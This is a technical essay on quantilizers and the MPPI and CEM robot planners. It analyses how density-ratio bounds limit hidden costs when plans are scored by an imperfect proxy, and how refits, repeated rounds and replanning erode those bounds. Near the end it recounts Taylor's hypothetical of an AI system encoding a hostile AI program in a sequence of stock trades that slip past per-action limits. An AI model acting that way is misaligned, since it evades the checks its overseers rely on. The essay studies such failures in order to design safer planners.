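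In practice the gap may be smaller. *Correlated Proxies* compares the two penalties on simulated control tasks, with each set to its best strength. When the penalty applied to how often an agent visits each combination of state and action, chi-squared beat KL on all four tasks tested this way: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world. The difference was large only in the grid world, at 9.17 against 6.86. Both penalties beat the base policy on every task, while agents trained without a penalty did far worse than the base policy.

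Chi-squared divergence and the ratio bound both belong to the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter called the order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use this family to obtain finite guarantees where KL divergence fails. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and as the order goes to infinity the divergence approaches the logarithm of the highest density ratio. The divergence is ln(1/q) at every order for a quantilizer, but for exponential weighting of Gaussian scores it grows in proportion to the order, without bound.

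A higher order gives a stronger guarantee from weaker assumptions about the hidden cost. For the chi-squared divergence, a lemma in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the planner's average of h by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root mean square of h under the base distribution, so the bound requires h to have finite variance. The table applies the three bounds to a disaster with a base probability of one in a million.

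| What the engineer knows about the planner | Most the disaster's probability can be | What h must have under the base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence is at most ln 10 | 22% | a light upper tail |
| chi-squared divergence is at most 9 | 0.32% | a finite variance |
| density ratio is at most 10 | 0.001% | a finite average |

The 0.1-quantilizer meets all three conditions. The drawback of the stricter measures is that the planner can't move far from the base policy. A later note on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that a chi-squared limit is probably useful only when the base policy is already capable.

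### Capping the weights

A small change to MPPI's weights restores the ratio bound. Suppose no plan in the batch may have a weight above 1/(qN). For any set of plans A,

$$\Pr(\text{chosen plan in } A) = E\Big[\sum_{i \text{ in } A} w_i\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{qN}\, N\, P(A) = \frac{P(A)}{q}$$

With N = 500 and q = 0.1, the cap is 2% per plan, and no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. As with a random elite, this holds whatever the batch size and however wrong the costs are, provided the planner draws the N plans independently from the base distribution and doesn't average them.

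The cap has to apply to the final weights:

1. Compute the usual MPPI weights, which sum to one.
2. Set every weight above 1/(qN) to exactly 1/(qN).
3. Scale up the remaining weights in proportion until the total is one again.
4. If this pushes another weight over the cap, repeat steps 2 and 3.

Clipping the weights and then dividing them all by their sum is a natural mistake, because the division can push a clipped weight back over the cap. On the cart with q = 1/4, the cap is 50% and plan B has a weight of 63.3%. Clipping lowers that weight to 50%, but dividing raises it to 57.7%. The correct procedure gives the following results.

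| Rule | Plan B | Plan G | Plan A | Other five | Average cost S | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI weights, λ = 1 | 63.3% | 23.3% | 8.6% | 4.8% | 1.57 | 5.1 |
| Capped, λ = 1 | 50% | 31.8% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 1.78 | 4 |
| Capped, λ = 0.25 | 50% | 49.1% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 1.51 | 4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 4 |

For very large batches, the capped rule draws from

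$$Q(x) = P(x)\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{q},\; c\,e^{-S(x)/\lambda}\right)$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution minimises MPPI's own objective among all those that respect the ceiling P(x)/q. To check this, consider moving a little probability from one plan to another. The objective changes by the difference between the two plans' values of S + λ ln(Q/P). Plans below the ceiling all have the same value, so moving probability between them gains nothing. Plans at the ceiling have a lower value and would attract more probability, but they can't take any. Since the objective is convex, no larger rearrangement does better.

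The formula covers a family of planners. As q approaches zero, the cap disappears and the distribution becomes MPPI's target. As λ approaches zero, it becomes the quantilizer's distribution. At q = 1, or as λ grows without limit, it becomes the base distribution. The cap makes the planner treat all plans below a certain cost as if they had the same cost, so a model error that lowers a plan's predicted cost past that level does not give the plan more weight.

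For a given ceiling on the ratio, the quantilizer still has the best average score, so an engineer who cares only about the score and the ceiling should take the temperature λ to zero. A positive temperature makes sense for someone who also wants to stay closer to the base distribution on average or to avoid a sharp cut-off between plans with nearly equal scores.

### Temperatures that adapt to each batch

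A good fixed λ is hard to find because it depends on the scale of the costs, so many planners adjust λ as they run. Unless λ has a minimum, the ceiling $e^{R/\lambda}$ can then grow arbitrarily large, but the largest weight in the batch still gives a limit.

*Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule of this kind. The planner subtracts the lowest cost in the batch from every cost, which doesn't change the weights but gives the best plan a value of $e^0 = 1$ before normalisation. The sum of these values, η, is a rough count of the plans that have substantial weight. The planner multiplies λ by 0.9 for the next round if η is above 10, and by 1.2 if η is below 5.

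The largest normalised weight is 1/η, so keeping η at 5 or more would limit the density ratio to N/5, or 20 for a batch of 100 independent draws. But the rule corrects λ only after the planner has used the batch. If one plan suddenly looks far better than the rest, perhaps because of a model error, η drops to nearly 1 and that plan gets almost all the weight before the rule can raise λ.

Solving for λ within the current batch would fix this. As λ rises, η rises continuously towards N, so the planner can choose λ so that η equals qN. The largest weight is then 1/(qN), and the ratio bound holds exactly. But one outlier raises the temperature for every plan. With 500 samples and q = 0.1, the planner would have to flatten the weights until the other 499 plans had about a tenth of the outlier's weight on average. A cap is usually better because it reduces the outlier's weight and leaves the others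 in the same proportions.

Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, solve for the temperature within each batch by limiting the KL divergence from the current sampling distribution instead of the largest weight. Their planner minimises the expected cost under this limit. The solution has exactly MPPI's weights, with λ set by the KL limit, unless an optional limit on how narrow the distribution may become takes effect. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, a maximum KL divergence of 2 gave the lowest cost with 100 samples and five rounds.

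That KL limit makes the planner insensitive to the scale of the costs, but it still allows one plan to take much of the weight. With the KL divergence from equal weights at 2, one plan in a batch of 100 can have 58% of the weight, so the ceiling on the density ratio is about 58. In a batch of 500, one plan can have 43%, and the ceiling is about 216. A cap at q = 0.1 would limit the ratio to 10 in both batches.

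### MPPI and CEM in experiments

Williams and colleagues ran what is still the largest comparison on a real vehicle. They drove their one-fifth-scale car around a roughly elliptical dirt track, 30 metres across at its widest, planning two seconds ahead. They tested MPPI and CEM at three target speeds, in both directions and with two learned models of the car, for a total of 24 settings. The car completed about 100 laps in each of 17 settings, over 1,700 laps and 100 kilometres in total. In the other seven, the driving was too reckless or unstable for the car to finish.

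Both planners used the same cost function and averaged their plans. CEM gave equal weight to the best 20%, and MPPI used λ = 12.5. Neither changed the spread of its samples, because the authors found that CEM's spread shrank too fast for a changing environment. These are the results with the more accurate model, a neural network:

| Target speed and direction | Successful laps, MPPI | Successful laps, CEM | Lap time, MPPI | Lap time, CEM |
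|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 100% | 17.0 s | 12.6 s |
| 6 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 100% | 16.0 s | 12.6 s |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 91% | 11.8 s | 10.7 s |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 85% | 12.2 s | 10.8 s |
| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 66% | 9.3 s | 8.4 s |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | under 50% | 10.1 s | not reported |

CEM was faster than MPPI but left the track more often. Williams and colleagues explain that CEM must give the top 20% of plans equal weight, even if some of them cross the boundary. MPPI can reject those plans, since a penalty of 10,000 at λ = 12.5 multiplies a plan's weight by e⁻⁸⁰⁰.

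This doesn't show that exponential weights are safer in general, because the cost function included the hazard being tested, the track boundary. Sharper selection helps with such a hazard, and CEM might have done much better with 5% elites, a setting the paper doesn't report. MPPI's own failures are more relevant to hidden cost, because its plans scored well and still took the car off the track. These failures came at 11 m/s in the clockwise direction, where the model predicted that the car would turn too sharply, but it actually turned too little.

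More recent simulations don't show a consistent advantage for exponential weights. Walker and colleagues, in their work on smooth control, compared the methods on the pole task and on backing up a truck with a trailer, using 20 to 300 samples and 100 runs per setting. Standard MPPI, which updates its plan once per time step, had much higher costs than the methods that ran three rounds, but used about a third of the computing time. Among the three-round methods, CEM had slightly lower costs than the exponentially weighted planner, but the exponentially weighted planner produced smoother controls.

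The version with a fixed KL limit generally did better than both when samples were scarce. On the truck task, it reached a lower cost in three rounds than planners with the adaptive rule did in ten, but took about 20% longer per step. These results all measure the cost the planner was given, so they can't show how the methods differ on harm that the cost function omits.

These newer planners also send the first input of the best plan they have found, rather than drawing a plan by weight. In a single round of independent draws, their ceiling is N at any temperature, the same as for the best elite, because the temperature affects only where they sample in the next round.

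## Refining a plan over several rounds

CEM planners usually run several rounds of sampling, scoring and updating before they send a command, and some versions of MPPI do too. Selecting again from plans that were already selected lowers the effective q, which weakens the quantilizer's guarantee but doesn't remove it. Refitting, which replaces the selected plans with a Gaussian, can remove the guarantee.

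### Repeated selection without a refit

Suppose the planner could draw fresh plans from exactly the distribution that each round selects. The first round keeps the top fraction ρ of the base distribution P and makes each of those plans 1/ρ times as likely. The second round keeps the top fraction ρ of what is left, which is the top ρ² of P, and multiplies the probabilities by 1/ρ again. After k rounds, the planner is a quantilizer with

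$$q = \rho^k$$

Five rounds with 10% elites are therefore equivalent to one quantilizer with q = 1/100,000. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million draws, the upper limit on the probability of disaster is 1 in 100,000 after one round and 1 in 10 after five.

For example, *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) describes a search that comes close to this rate. The task is to find a hidden string of ten bits, given only the number of bits each guess gets right. CEM started with every bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, drew 50 guesses per round and kept the top 10%. After three rounds it produced only the hidden string, which had a 1 in 1,024 chance per draw at the start, so the string's probability rose by a factor of 1,024. Three exact rounds at 10% could raise it by a factor of at most 1,000.

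Some planners keep a different fraction of plans in each round. Walker and colleagues explain that iCEM can draw fewer plans in later rounds, though never fewer than twice the number of elites. The combined ceiling is then the product of the rounds' separate ceilings. If the first round draws 300 plans, each round keeps 30 elites, and the batch shrinks by a factor of 1.25 each time, the ceiling after five rounds is about 10,700, compared with 100,000 if every round drew 300 plans.

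Exponential weighting compounds in a similar way. One round turns P into a distribution proportional to $P e^{-S/\lambda}$. Sampling from that and weighting by $e^{-S/\lambda}$ again gives $P e^{-2S/\lambda}$, and k rounds give $P e^{-kS/\lambda}$. So k rounds at temperature λ equal one round at λ/k. Five rounds at λ = 12.5, the setting in the dirt-track experiment, would equal one round at 2.5. If the scores are Gaussian under the base distribution, each round raises their mean by the same amount, and the KL divergence from P grows with the square of the number of rounds. A temperature that gives a KL divergence of 2.3 after one round gives 20.7 after three.

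An engineer who knows the number of rounds can allow for this compounding. To end with q = 0.1 after five exact rounds, the planner should keep the top 63% each time, since 0.63⁵ is about 0.1. For a final temperature of 12.5, it should use a temperature of 62.5 in each round.

The assumption of fresh draws is hard to meet. After a round, the planner has only a few dozen elites, and drawing from them again would only repeat them. It could find new plans in the top 1/100,000 by sampling the base distribution, but each one would take about 100,000 draws. Planners refit because they can sample any number of new plans from a Gaussian fitted to the elites.

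### What a Gaussian refit changes

Take a plan with a single number, such as one steering angle. Let the base distribution be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let the refit have mean m and standard deviation s. The density ratio at x is

$$\frac{\sigma}{s}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

If s is smaller than σ, the exponent is largest at x = mσ²/(σ² − s²). Substituting that value gives the peak ratio:

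$$\frac{\sigma}{s}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m^2}{2(\sigma^2-s^2)}\right)$$

If s is at least σ, the ratio grows without limit far from the centre, unless the refit is identical to the base distribution.

In the simplest case, the score is x itself and σ = 1. The table shows what happens when a planner with very large batches keeps the top 10% and refits three times.

| Round | Mean of the refit | Spread of the refit | Peak density ratio | Ceiling with exact selection | Best average score any distribution could reach with this peak ratio |
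|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 15.5 | 10 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.17 | 139 | 100 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.07 | 686 | 1,000 | 3.26 |

The first refit exceeds the quantilizer's ceiling of 10 because a Gaussian concentrates around its mean, while the quantilizer keeps the shape of the base distribution above the cut-off. The Gaussian also puts 12% of its draws below the cut-off, among plans the planner has just rejected. By the third round the peak is lower than exact selection would allow, but only because the search is stalling. The spread shrinks to 0.41 of its previous value each round, so the mean can never pass 2.98. The planner also loses the quantilizer's optimality, since in every round a quantilizer with the same peak ratio would have a better average score (last column).

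Real plans contain many numbers, and the planner refits them to few elites. Suppose a plan has 100 numbers, the score depends only on the first, and the planner refits each number separately to 50 elites. In each of the other 99 numbers, the elites are 50 random draws from the base distribution, and their spread exceeds the base distribution's about 43% of the time. A larger spread in even one number makes the peak ratio infinite. The chance that none of the 99 has a larger spread is about 10⁻²⁴, so in practice the refit always has an infinite peak ratio.

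At first this matters only for extreme plans. With 50 elites, a sampling error of 10% in the spread is typical, and a spread that much too large makes a value five standard deviations from the centre about eight times as likely. Because the guarantee has to hold for every hidden cost, including one that falls on extreme plans, it fails after the refit.

#### When the good plans lie on both sides

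The refit does much more damage if the elites form two groups. Suppose there is a post in front of the cart, and the cart's steering angle has a base distribution centred on straight ahead with a standard deviation of 10°. The score is the size of the angle, so sharper turns in either direction score higher.

The top 10% are the turns sharper than 16.4°, to the left or to the right. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is 21°, so the refitted Gaussian is centred on the post, like the original, but is twice as wide. 57% of the new plans fall within 16.4° of straight ahead, the region the planner just rejected.

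The wider tails are more dangerous. Suppose the cart tips over in any turn sharper than 40°, and the score ignores this.

| Probability of a turn sharper than 40° | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Exact selection, top 10% each round | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160 |
| Gaussian refit | 1 in 18 | 1 in 3 |

With this score, each refit doubles the spread again. Only the steering limits stop this growth, and they restore a finite ceiling. If the planner clips every angle to at most 30°, the probability of full lock rises from 0.27% to 15% in the first round, a factor of 56. But such factors can multiply when a plan contains many angles.

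The damage comes mainly from fitting one Gaussian to two groups of plans. If the planner fits a separate Gaussian to each side, the peak ratio after one round is about 16, close to the figure for a one-sided score, and only 13% of the new plans fall in the rejected region. But an engineer can't rely on this fix, because the number of groups depends on the situation and may change while the robot drives.

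### Anchoring to the original base distribution

A planner can refit its sampling distribution any number of times and still target the original quantilizer, provided it corrects for the refits. The earliest form of CEM already makes this correction because it estimates probabilities, which are defined only relative to a fixed distribution.

In one example from de Boer and colleagues, a network has five links of random length, and the aim is to find how often the shortest route is longer than 2. Five rounds with 1,000 samples each raised the threshold from 0.58 to 2. By then the average length of the first link had risen from 0.25 to 1.69, so long routes were common. To undo this shift, the method gives each sample a *likelihood ratio*

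$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{g(x)}$$

where g is the distribution that produced the sample. This is the density ratio upside down. A sample that the refit makes 200 times as likely counts for 1/200. A final run of 100,000 samples put the probability at 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%.

The method also uses W in every refit, so each new distribution approximates the top part of the original base distribution P. A planner that does this is *anchored*. Its target stays defined relative to P even as its sampling distribution changes.

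The optimisation version of CEM is almost the same algorithm with W set to 1. De Boer and colleagues explain that the starting distribution is "quite arbitrary" in that setting, so correcting back to it would be meaningless. The control version derived by Walker and colleagues also drops W, which is reasonable if the only goal is a plan that scores well on the objective. But if the base distribution models careful human driving, dropping W discards the standard for measuring harm.

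#### An anchored quantilizer

With likelihood ratios, a planner can keep the ratio bound exactly, even in a small batch. After any number of refits, it finishes as follows:

1. Draw N fresh plans from the latest refit g and compute W for each.
2. Go down the ranking by proxy score, adding up the values of W, until the sum reaches qN.
3. Draw one of the plans collected, with probability proportional to its W.
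4. If all N plans together don't reach qN, use a fallback, such as a controlled stop.

In step 3, the chance of picking plan i is its W divided by a total of at least qN. For any set of plans A, the average of W over draws from g, counting only the plans in A, is at most P(A). Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{chosen plan in } A) \;\le\; \frac{1}{qN}\,E\Big[\sum_{i \text{ in } A} W_i\Big] \;\le\; \frac{P(A)}{q}$$

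If the planner never refits, every W is 1 and the procedure is the random-elite rule with k = qN elites. As with that rule, the bound holds however wrong the score is. It does not cover harm that the fallback causes, and it requires a base distribution whose density the planner can compute.

Anchoring is worth the extra work only if good plans are rare. At q = 0.1, one batch from the base distribution already contains plenty of elites. At q = 0.001, two batches of 500 contain only one elite on average. If the refit makes elites 200 times as likely, each has a W of 0.005, so 100 of them reach the required total of 0.5. Finding 100 elites in the base distribution would take about 100,000 draws.

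The fallback in step 4 also triggers when the search has narrowed too far. Almost every draw from the third refit in the table above lies between 2.56 and 2.98, a range that holds only 0.4% of the base distribution. A planner with q = 0.01 would therefore almost always stop instead of sending one of those plans.

### What anchoring costs in samples

The weight W differs from plan to plan, so some plans in the batch count more than others. The usual measure of how much this reduces the useful size of the batch is the effective sample size, (ΣW)² / ΣW². It equals the number of plans if all weights are equal and falls to 1 if one plan has all the weight.

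If the target is the top 0.1% of a one-dimensional Gaussian, and the planner samples from a Gaussian of the same width centred on the cut-off, 500 draws give an effective sample size of about 111 for the target. Matching that by sampling from the base distribution would take about 111,000 draws.

The trouble comes from the other numbers in the plan. A formula in Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, gives the cost. If two Gaussians have the same spread and their means differ by h, measured in standard deviations, the variance of the likelihood ratio is

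$$e^{\|h\|^2}-1$$

For a long plan, ‖h‖² adds up the squared shifts of all its numbers. A shift in a number that doesn't affect the score divides the effective sample size by $e^{h^2}$ and brings no benefit.

Such shifts happen by chance in every refit. The mean of 50 random elites misses the true centre by about 0.14 standard deviations in each number. Over 99 irrelevant numbers, the squared errors add up to about 2, which cuts the effective sample size by a factor of about 7, from 111 to 15. If the errors grew to 0.3 standard deviations each, the factor would be about 7,400 and the batch would be useless.

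An anchored planner should therefore refit as few numbers as possible. Wang and colleagues plan for a simulated four-legged robot with 12 inputs over 26 time steps. Choosing every input at every step would take 312 numbers, but they describe each input by a smooth curve through six points and optimise only those 72 numbers. With the same chance error of 0.14 per number, this reduces the loss from a factor of about 500 to about 4. The base distribution must then be defined over these curves.

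Another precaution is to draw part of each batch from the original base distribution. If a tenth of the plans come from P and the planner computes W against the mixture of both sources, no W can exceed 10. This prevents a rare plan from getting an enormous weight, although a few base draws may still dominate the batch. Williams and colleagues similarly draw under 1% of their plans from noise around zero, but they do so to let the planner recover if a disturbance makes its current plan useless.

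### The anchor in MPPI

Standard MPPI updates its plan only once per time step, so its updates don't compound within a single planning call. In iterated versions they do, unless the planner corrects for sampling around the current plan instead of from the base distribution. In the full algorithm of Williams and colleagues, the parameter α sets how much of this correction to make. The algorithm samples around the current plan û but treats noise around αû as the base distribution. At α = 0 the base stays fixed at noise around zero, and at α = 1 it is noise around the current plan.

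To apply the correction, the planner adds a term to each plan's cost. For a single number v with noise of standard deviation σ, the term is

$$\lambda(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\hat{u}\,v}{\sigma^2}$$

For example, suppose the current steering angle is −20°, σ = 10°, and two samples at −30° and −10° have equal cost S. At α = 0, the sample at −30° gets 1/55 of the other's weight, as the fixed base distribution requires. At α = 0.5 it gets about 1/7, and at α = 1 the two weights are equal.

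At α = 0, the target is the same in every round, so further rounds only improve the planner's estimate of it. At α = 1, k rounds have the same effect as one round at temperature λ/k. If the cost falls linearly in some direction, intermediate values of α limit the total movement. Each round then moves the target's mean to αû plus a fixed step, so the mean settles at 1/(1 − α) times that step. A planner with α = 0 would shift by the same amount at temperature λ(1 − α). With α = 0.9, the planner can move ten times as far as in one round, and the KL divergence is then 100 times as large.

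Williams and colleagues introduced α for practical reasons. With a fixed base, lowering λ to sharpen the selection also reduces the penalty on large control inputs, and the planner can become numerically unstable. A base near the current plan also gives smoother motion. Newer planners still use the fixed base. *Soft MPCritic* (2026), for example, uses MPPI weights that include the full correction back to noise around zero. For safety, α is worth checking before the temperature, because at α = 1 the temperature alone doesn't limit how far repeated rounds can move the plan.

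Even at α = 0, MPPI lacks the quantilizer's bound, because it still uses exponential weights and averages the plans.

### What common safeguards limit

Engineers use many rules to keep a refit from narrowing the distribution too soon or moving it too far. One way to judge these rules on safety is by whether they limit change from the previous round or from the original base distribution. Most limit only change from the previous round, and some limit only how narrow the distribution becomes.

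#### Constant spread, smoothing and added noise

Williams and colleagues settled on a constant spread after trying several simple ways of letting it shrink and grow again, none of which worked well in general. A constant spread doesn't limit how far the mean moves. Because s stays equal to σ, the peak ratio becomes infinite as soon as the mean moves at all. The chi-squared divergence stays finite but grows quickly. In one dimension, it is 1.7 when the mean has moved by one standard deviation and about 8,100 when it has moved by three.

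Smoothing mixes the new parameters with those of the previous round. De Boer and colleagues recommend giving the new ones a weight between 0.4 and 0.9. They use smoothing mainly for discrete choices, where an option whose probability reaches zero can never be sampled again. Smoothing slows the drift away from the base distribution but doesn't limit how far it goes. With a weight of 0.7 on the new parameters, the starting parameters make up 0.24% of the mix after five rounds.

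Adding noise to each refit keeps the distribution from collapsing to a point, and a moderate amount lowers the peak ratio. In the one-sided example, increasing the third refit's spread from 0.07 to 0.32 lowers its peak ratio from 686 to 227. Increasing the spread further raises the ratio again, and the ratio becomes infinite when the spread reaches that of the base distribution. So no fixed amount of noise is safe for every refit.

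#### Cooling driven by entropy

Some planners deliberately lower the temperature from one round to the next. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets the cooling rate by the entropy of the weights, which is high when the weight is spread over many plans. The planner cools quickly when entropy is high and slowly when it is low, and it multiplies the sampling variance by the same factor as the temperature.

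The temperature provably goes to zero, so the planner approaches the single plan that scores best on its objective, as intended. On a task with three obstacles, the median number of rounds fell from 48 to 13, and every run still succeeded. In a narrow corridor, where every method performed poorly, the success rate rose from 16% to 22%.

The noise narrows in every round, which is the wrong direction for a quantilizer. The weights still refer back to noise around zero, but that reference is no longer the original base distribution. On the three-obstacle task, the effective sample size fell from 91% of the batch to below 0.1% within four rounds. With 3,000 plans, this means fewer than three effective plans, so a single plan had over a third of the weight. The method slows the cooling when the entropy gets low, but the threshold comes from the sampling error in the average plan, not from any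 limit on harm. This feature was on in that test and did not prevent the collapse.

#### Trust regions

A trust region, such as the KL limit of Walker and colleagues, restricts how far each round's update may go, but small updates can still add up to a large change. If the spread stays the same, a KL limit of 2 lets the mean move two standard deviations per round. After five rounds in the same direction, the mean can be ten standard deviations from the start, where the KL divergence from the original base is 50. A quantilizer with that divergence would have q = 2 × 10⁻²². In general, the divergence after k such steps is k² times the limit.

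Their results also show that small steps don't keep a planner near its starting point. They found that a planner with a tighter limit on each step can reach a lower cost if it has time for many rounds. The optional floor on entropy can also help a planner move further from its starting point. In a test with a two-step plan and a starting point far from the best solution, planners without the floor narrowed to a point before they got there. With the floor, the planner kept exploring and reached the best solution.

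The refit is a separate source of error. Walker and colleagues write that it adds no error when the entropy floor is inactive, but as they note in their derivation, this is true only for quadratic costs. When a post is in the way, the exact solution can have two peaks, which the Gaussian can't match because it has only one.

Their method would become anchored if the constraint used the original base distribution P instead of the previous round's distribution. The solution would then be MPPI's target distribution for P, at the temperature that meets the limit, and more rounds could not push the target beyond that distribution. The planner would have to use likelihood ratios, which would require more samples. The constraint would also limit only the KL divergence, so rare disasters could still become much more likely.

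Other trust regions also have a moving centre. *Bregman Centroid Guided Cross-Entropy Method* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) runs several CEM searches side by side and regularly replaces the least useful one with a new search near the weighted average of all the searches. This keeps them from converging on the same solution too early. The method improved learning on most of six control tasks when the model made a single prediction, but made no clear difference when the model represented its own uncertainty. Because the centre moves with the searches, the trust region does not limit how far they can move from the original base distribution.

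#### Limits on likelihood ratios

Wang and colleagues try to limit the density ratio itself. Their planners simulate one batch of 1,024 plans, then make 100 small updates to the Gaussian's mean, reusing the same plans each time. After every update, they compute how much more likely each plan is under the updated Gaussian than under the distribution that produced the batch.

PPO-MPPI gives no further credit for raising a good plan's ratio above 1.9. This removes the incentive to exceed 1.9 but does not prevent it, and the PPO-MPPI paper notes that large shifts remain possible. SPO-MPPI applies a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1. The penalty resembles the chi-squared divergence, but its weight is so small that the preferred ratio for a good plan is 21. Both methods check the ratio only at the sampled plans. If a Gaussian's mean shifts while its spread stays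 the same, the ratio is still unbounded over the full set of possible plans.

The idea works well for saving computing time. When the simulated four-legged robot had to walk at 1.5 metres per second, standard MPPI averaged 1.01, PPO-MPPI 1.29 and SPO-MPPI 1.28. DIAL-MPC, which simulates a new batch in each of five stages, reached 1.32 but took about four times as long per command as PPO-MPPI and SPO-MPPI.

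Within one planning call, these planners measure change against the distribution they started with, which stays fixed. But that distribution is centred on the plan left over from the previous time step, and the planners replace it at the next time step.

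## Replanning at every time step

A robot that replans 40 times a second makes 2,400 decisions a minute, but the quantilizer's cost bound applies to one decision at a time. Even if a perfect quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every decision, the hidden cost of the whole run can be far more than ten times what it would be under the base distribution.

### Selecting in each game or across both

Taylor shows this with two unrelated games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1, and that number is its score. The base distribution is uniform. The agent can take the top 12.5% in each game separately, naming a random number above 0.875 each time. Or it can treat the two numbers as one choice and take the top 12.5% of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

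Suppose the hidden cost falls only on pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875.

| Selection | Chance that both numbers exceed 0.875 | Hidden cost relative to the base | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base distribution) | 1 in 64 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top 12.5% of pairs | 1 in 8 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Top 12.5% in each game | always | 64 | 1.88 |

Selecting pairs keeps the expected ceiling of 8. Selecting separately in each game multiplies the two ceilings, giving 64. The higher score comes from this extra selection, since a quantilizer that took the top 1/64 of pairs would also average 1.88.

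The same multiplication happens in any run of T decisions. Let $P_t$ and $Q_t$ be the base's and the planner's distributions over the next action $a_t$, given everything that has happened so far. The probability of a whole run is a product of action probabilities and of probabilities for how the world responds. The world's part is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{run under the planner})}{\Pr(\text{run under the base})} \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t(a_t)}{P_t(a_t)} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

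This bound holds for any non-negative hidden cost, however wrong the planner's model is, but it soon becomes useless. With q = 0.1, it reaches a million times the base distribution's expected cost after six decisions, which take 0.15 seconds at 40 decisions a second. From then on, it no longer limits the probability of a disaster that the base distribution causes in one run out of a million.

An agent can avoid the multiplication by choosing only once. Carey has the quantilizer pick a whole policy, a rule for acting in every situation. If the agent draws one policy from the top tenth of a trusted distribution over policies and follows it to the end, the ceiling for the whole run is 10. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also draws one policy and keeps to it. It favours policies that collect their reward from many states, because a policy that collects it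 all from one state may have found the state with the faulty reward.

A policy chosen once can still react to surprises. But someone has to supply a trusted distribution over policies, and the agent has to predict how well each one would do over the entire run. CEM and MPPI look only a few seconds ahead because longer predictions take a lot of computation and are unreliable.

### Harm that adds up, and harm in the pattern

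Taylor's example depends on a hidden cost that appears only when both numbers are high. If each game instead has its own hidden cost, and the total is their sum, the ceiling returns to 1/q:

$$E_Q\Big[\sum_t c_t(a_t)\Big] = \sum_t E_Q[c_t(a_t)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_t E_P[c_t(a_t)]$$

For example, if every number above 0.875 causes one unit of harm, the expected harm over the two games is 0.25 units under the base distribution and 2 units, or 8 times as much, for the agent that selects in each game.

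The additive assumption matters a lot over a long run. Suppose each decision is a separate game in which the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. Over 2,400 decisions, the expected number of accidents under the base distribution is 0.0024. Selecting with q = 0.1 each time raises this to at most 0.024. The chance of at least one accident can't exceed the expected number, so it is at most 2.4%.

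Taylor warns that the assumption can fail badly. In Taylor's example, an AI system buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the base distribution assigns each option a probability of 50%. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million bits it runs them as a program. If the trades encode the source code of a hostile AI system, the computer will start that system.

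No single trade in this sequence is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Adding up the harm from each trade would therefore give at most twice the base distribution's harm. But the base distribution produces that exact sequence with probability only $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Taylor doesn't expect a quantilizer to write such a program, because its scores would have to favour the right trade every minute for almost two years. The example shows only that limits on individual actions can't rule such a program out.

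More ordinary versions of this problem occur in robots. Suppose a motor burns out after 20 full-power commands in a row, and the cost function doesn't account for this. If the base distribution uses full power on a random tenth of its commands, the probability that any given 20 consecutive commands are all full power is $10^{-20}$. But if full power always scores best, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at every step and burns out the motor in half a second.

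An engineer could make this cost additive by including the motor's temperature in the robot's state and penalizing each time step when the motor is too hot. But the harm at each step then depends on a state that earlier actions produced, so the steps are no longer separate games.

### When actions change the next state

A cart can be in three places: at the centre of a path, at its edge or on top of a power cable. From the centre it can hold its course or drift to the edge. From the edge it can return to the centre or drift onto the cable. From the cable it always returns to the centre. The base policy drifts one time in ten. The proxy score is 0 at the centre, 1 at the edge and 2 on the cable, because drifting shortens the route. Each time step on the cable does one unit of hidden damage.

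This damage is additive. The base policy spends 0.9% of its time on the cable in the long run. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that scores one step at a time always drifts, so it cycles through the three places and spends a third of its time on the cable. Its hidden cost is 37 times the base policy's, although it makes no action more than 10 times as likely as the base policy does.

The proof for separate games fails here because it compares the two agents in the same situation. When the cart is at the edge, the quantilizer is 10 times as likely to drift onto the cable. But it also reaches the edge 3.7 times as often, and the two factors multiply. If the cart needed five drifts in a row to reach the cable, and any other choice returned it to the centre, the factor would be about 18,500.

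*Correlated Proxies* shows the same effect in a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy reward includes the price of insulin, so the trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. These small underdoses accumulate, and the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that a penalty on changes in how often an agent visits each state can guarantee a floor on its true reward, while almost all penalties on changes in its action probabilities fail to do so.

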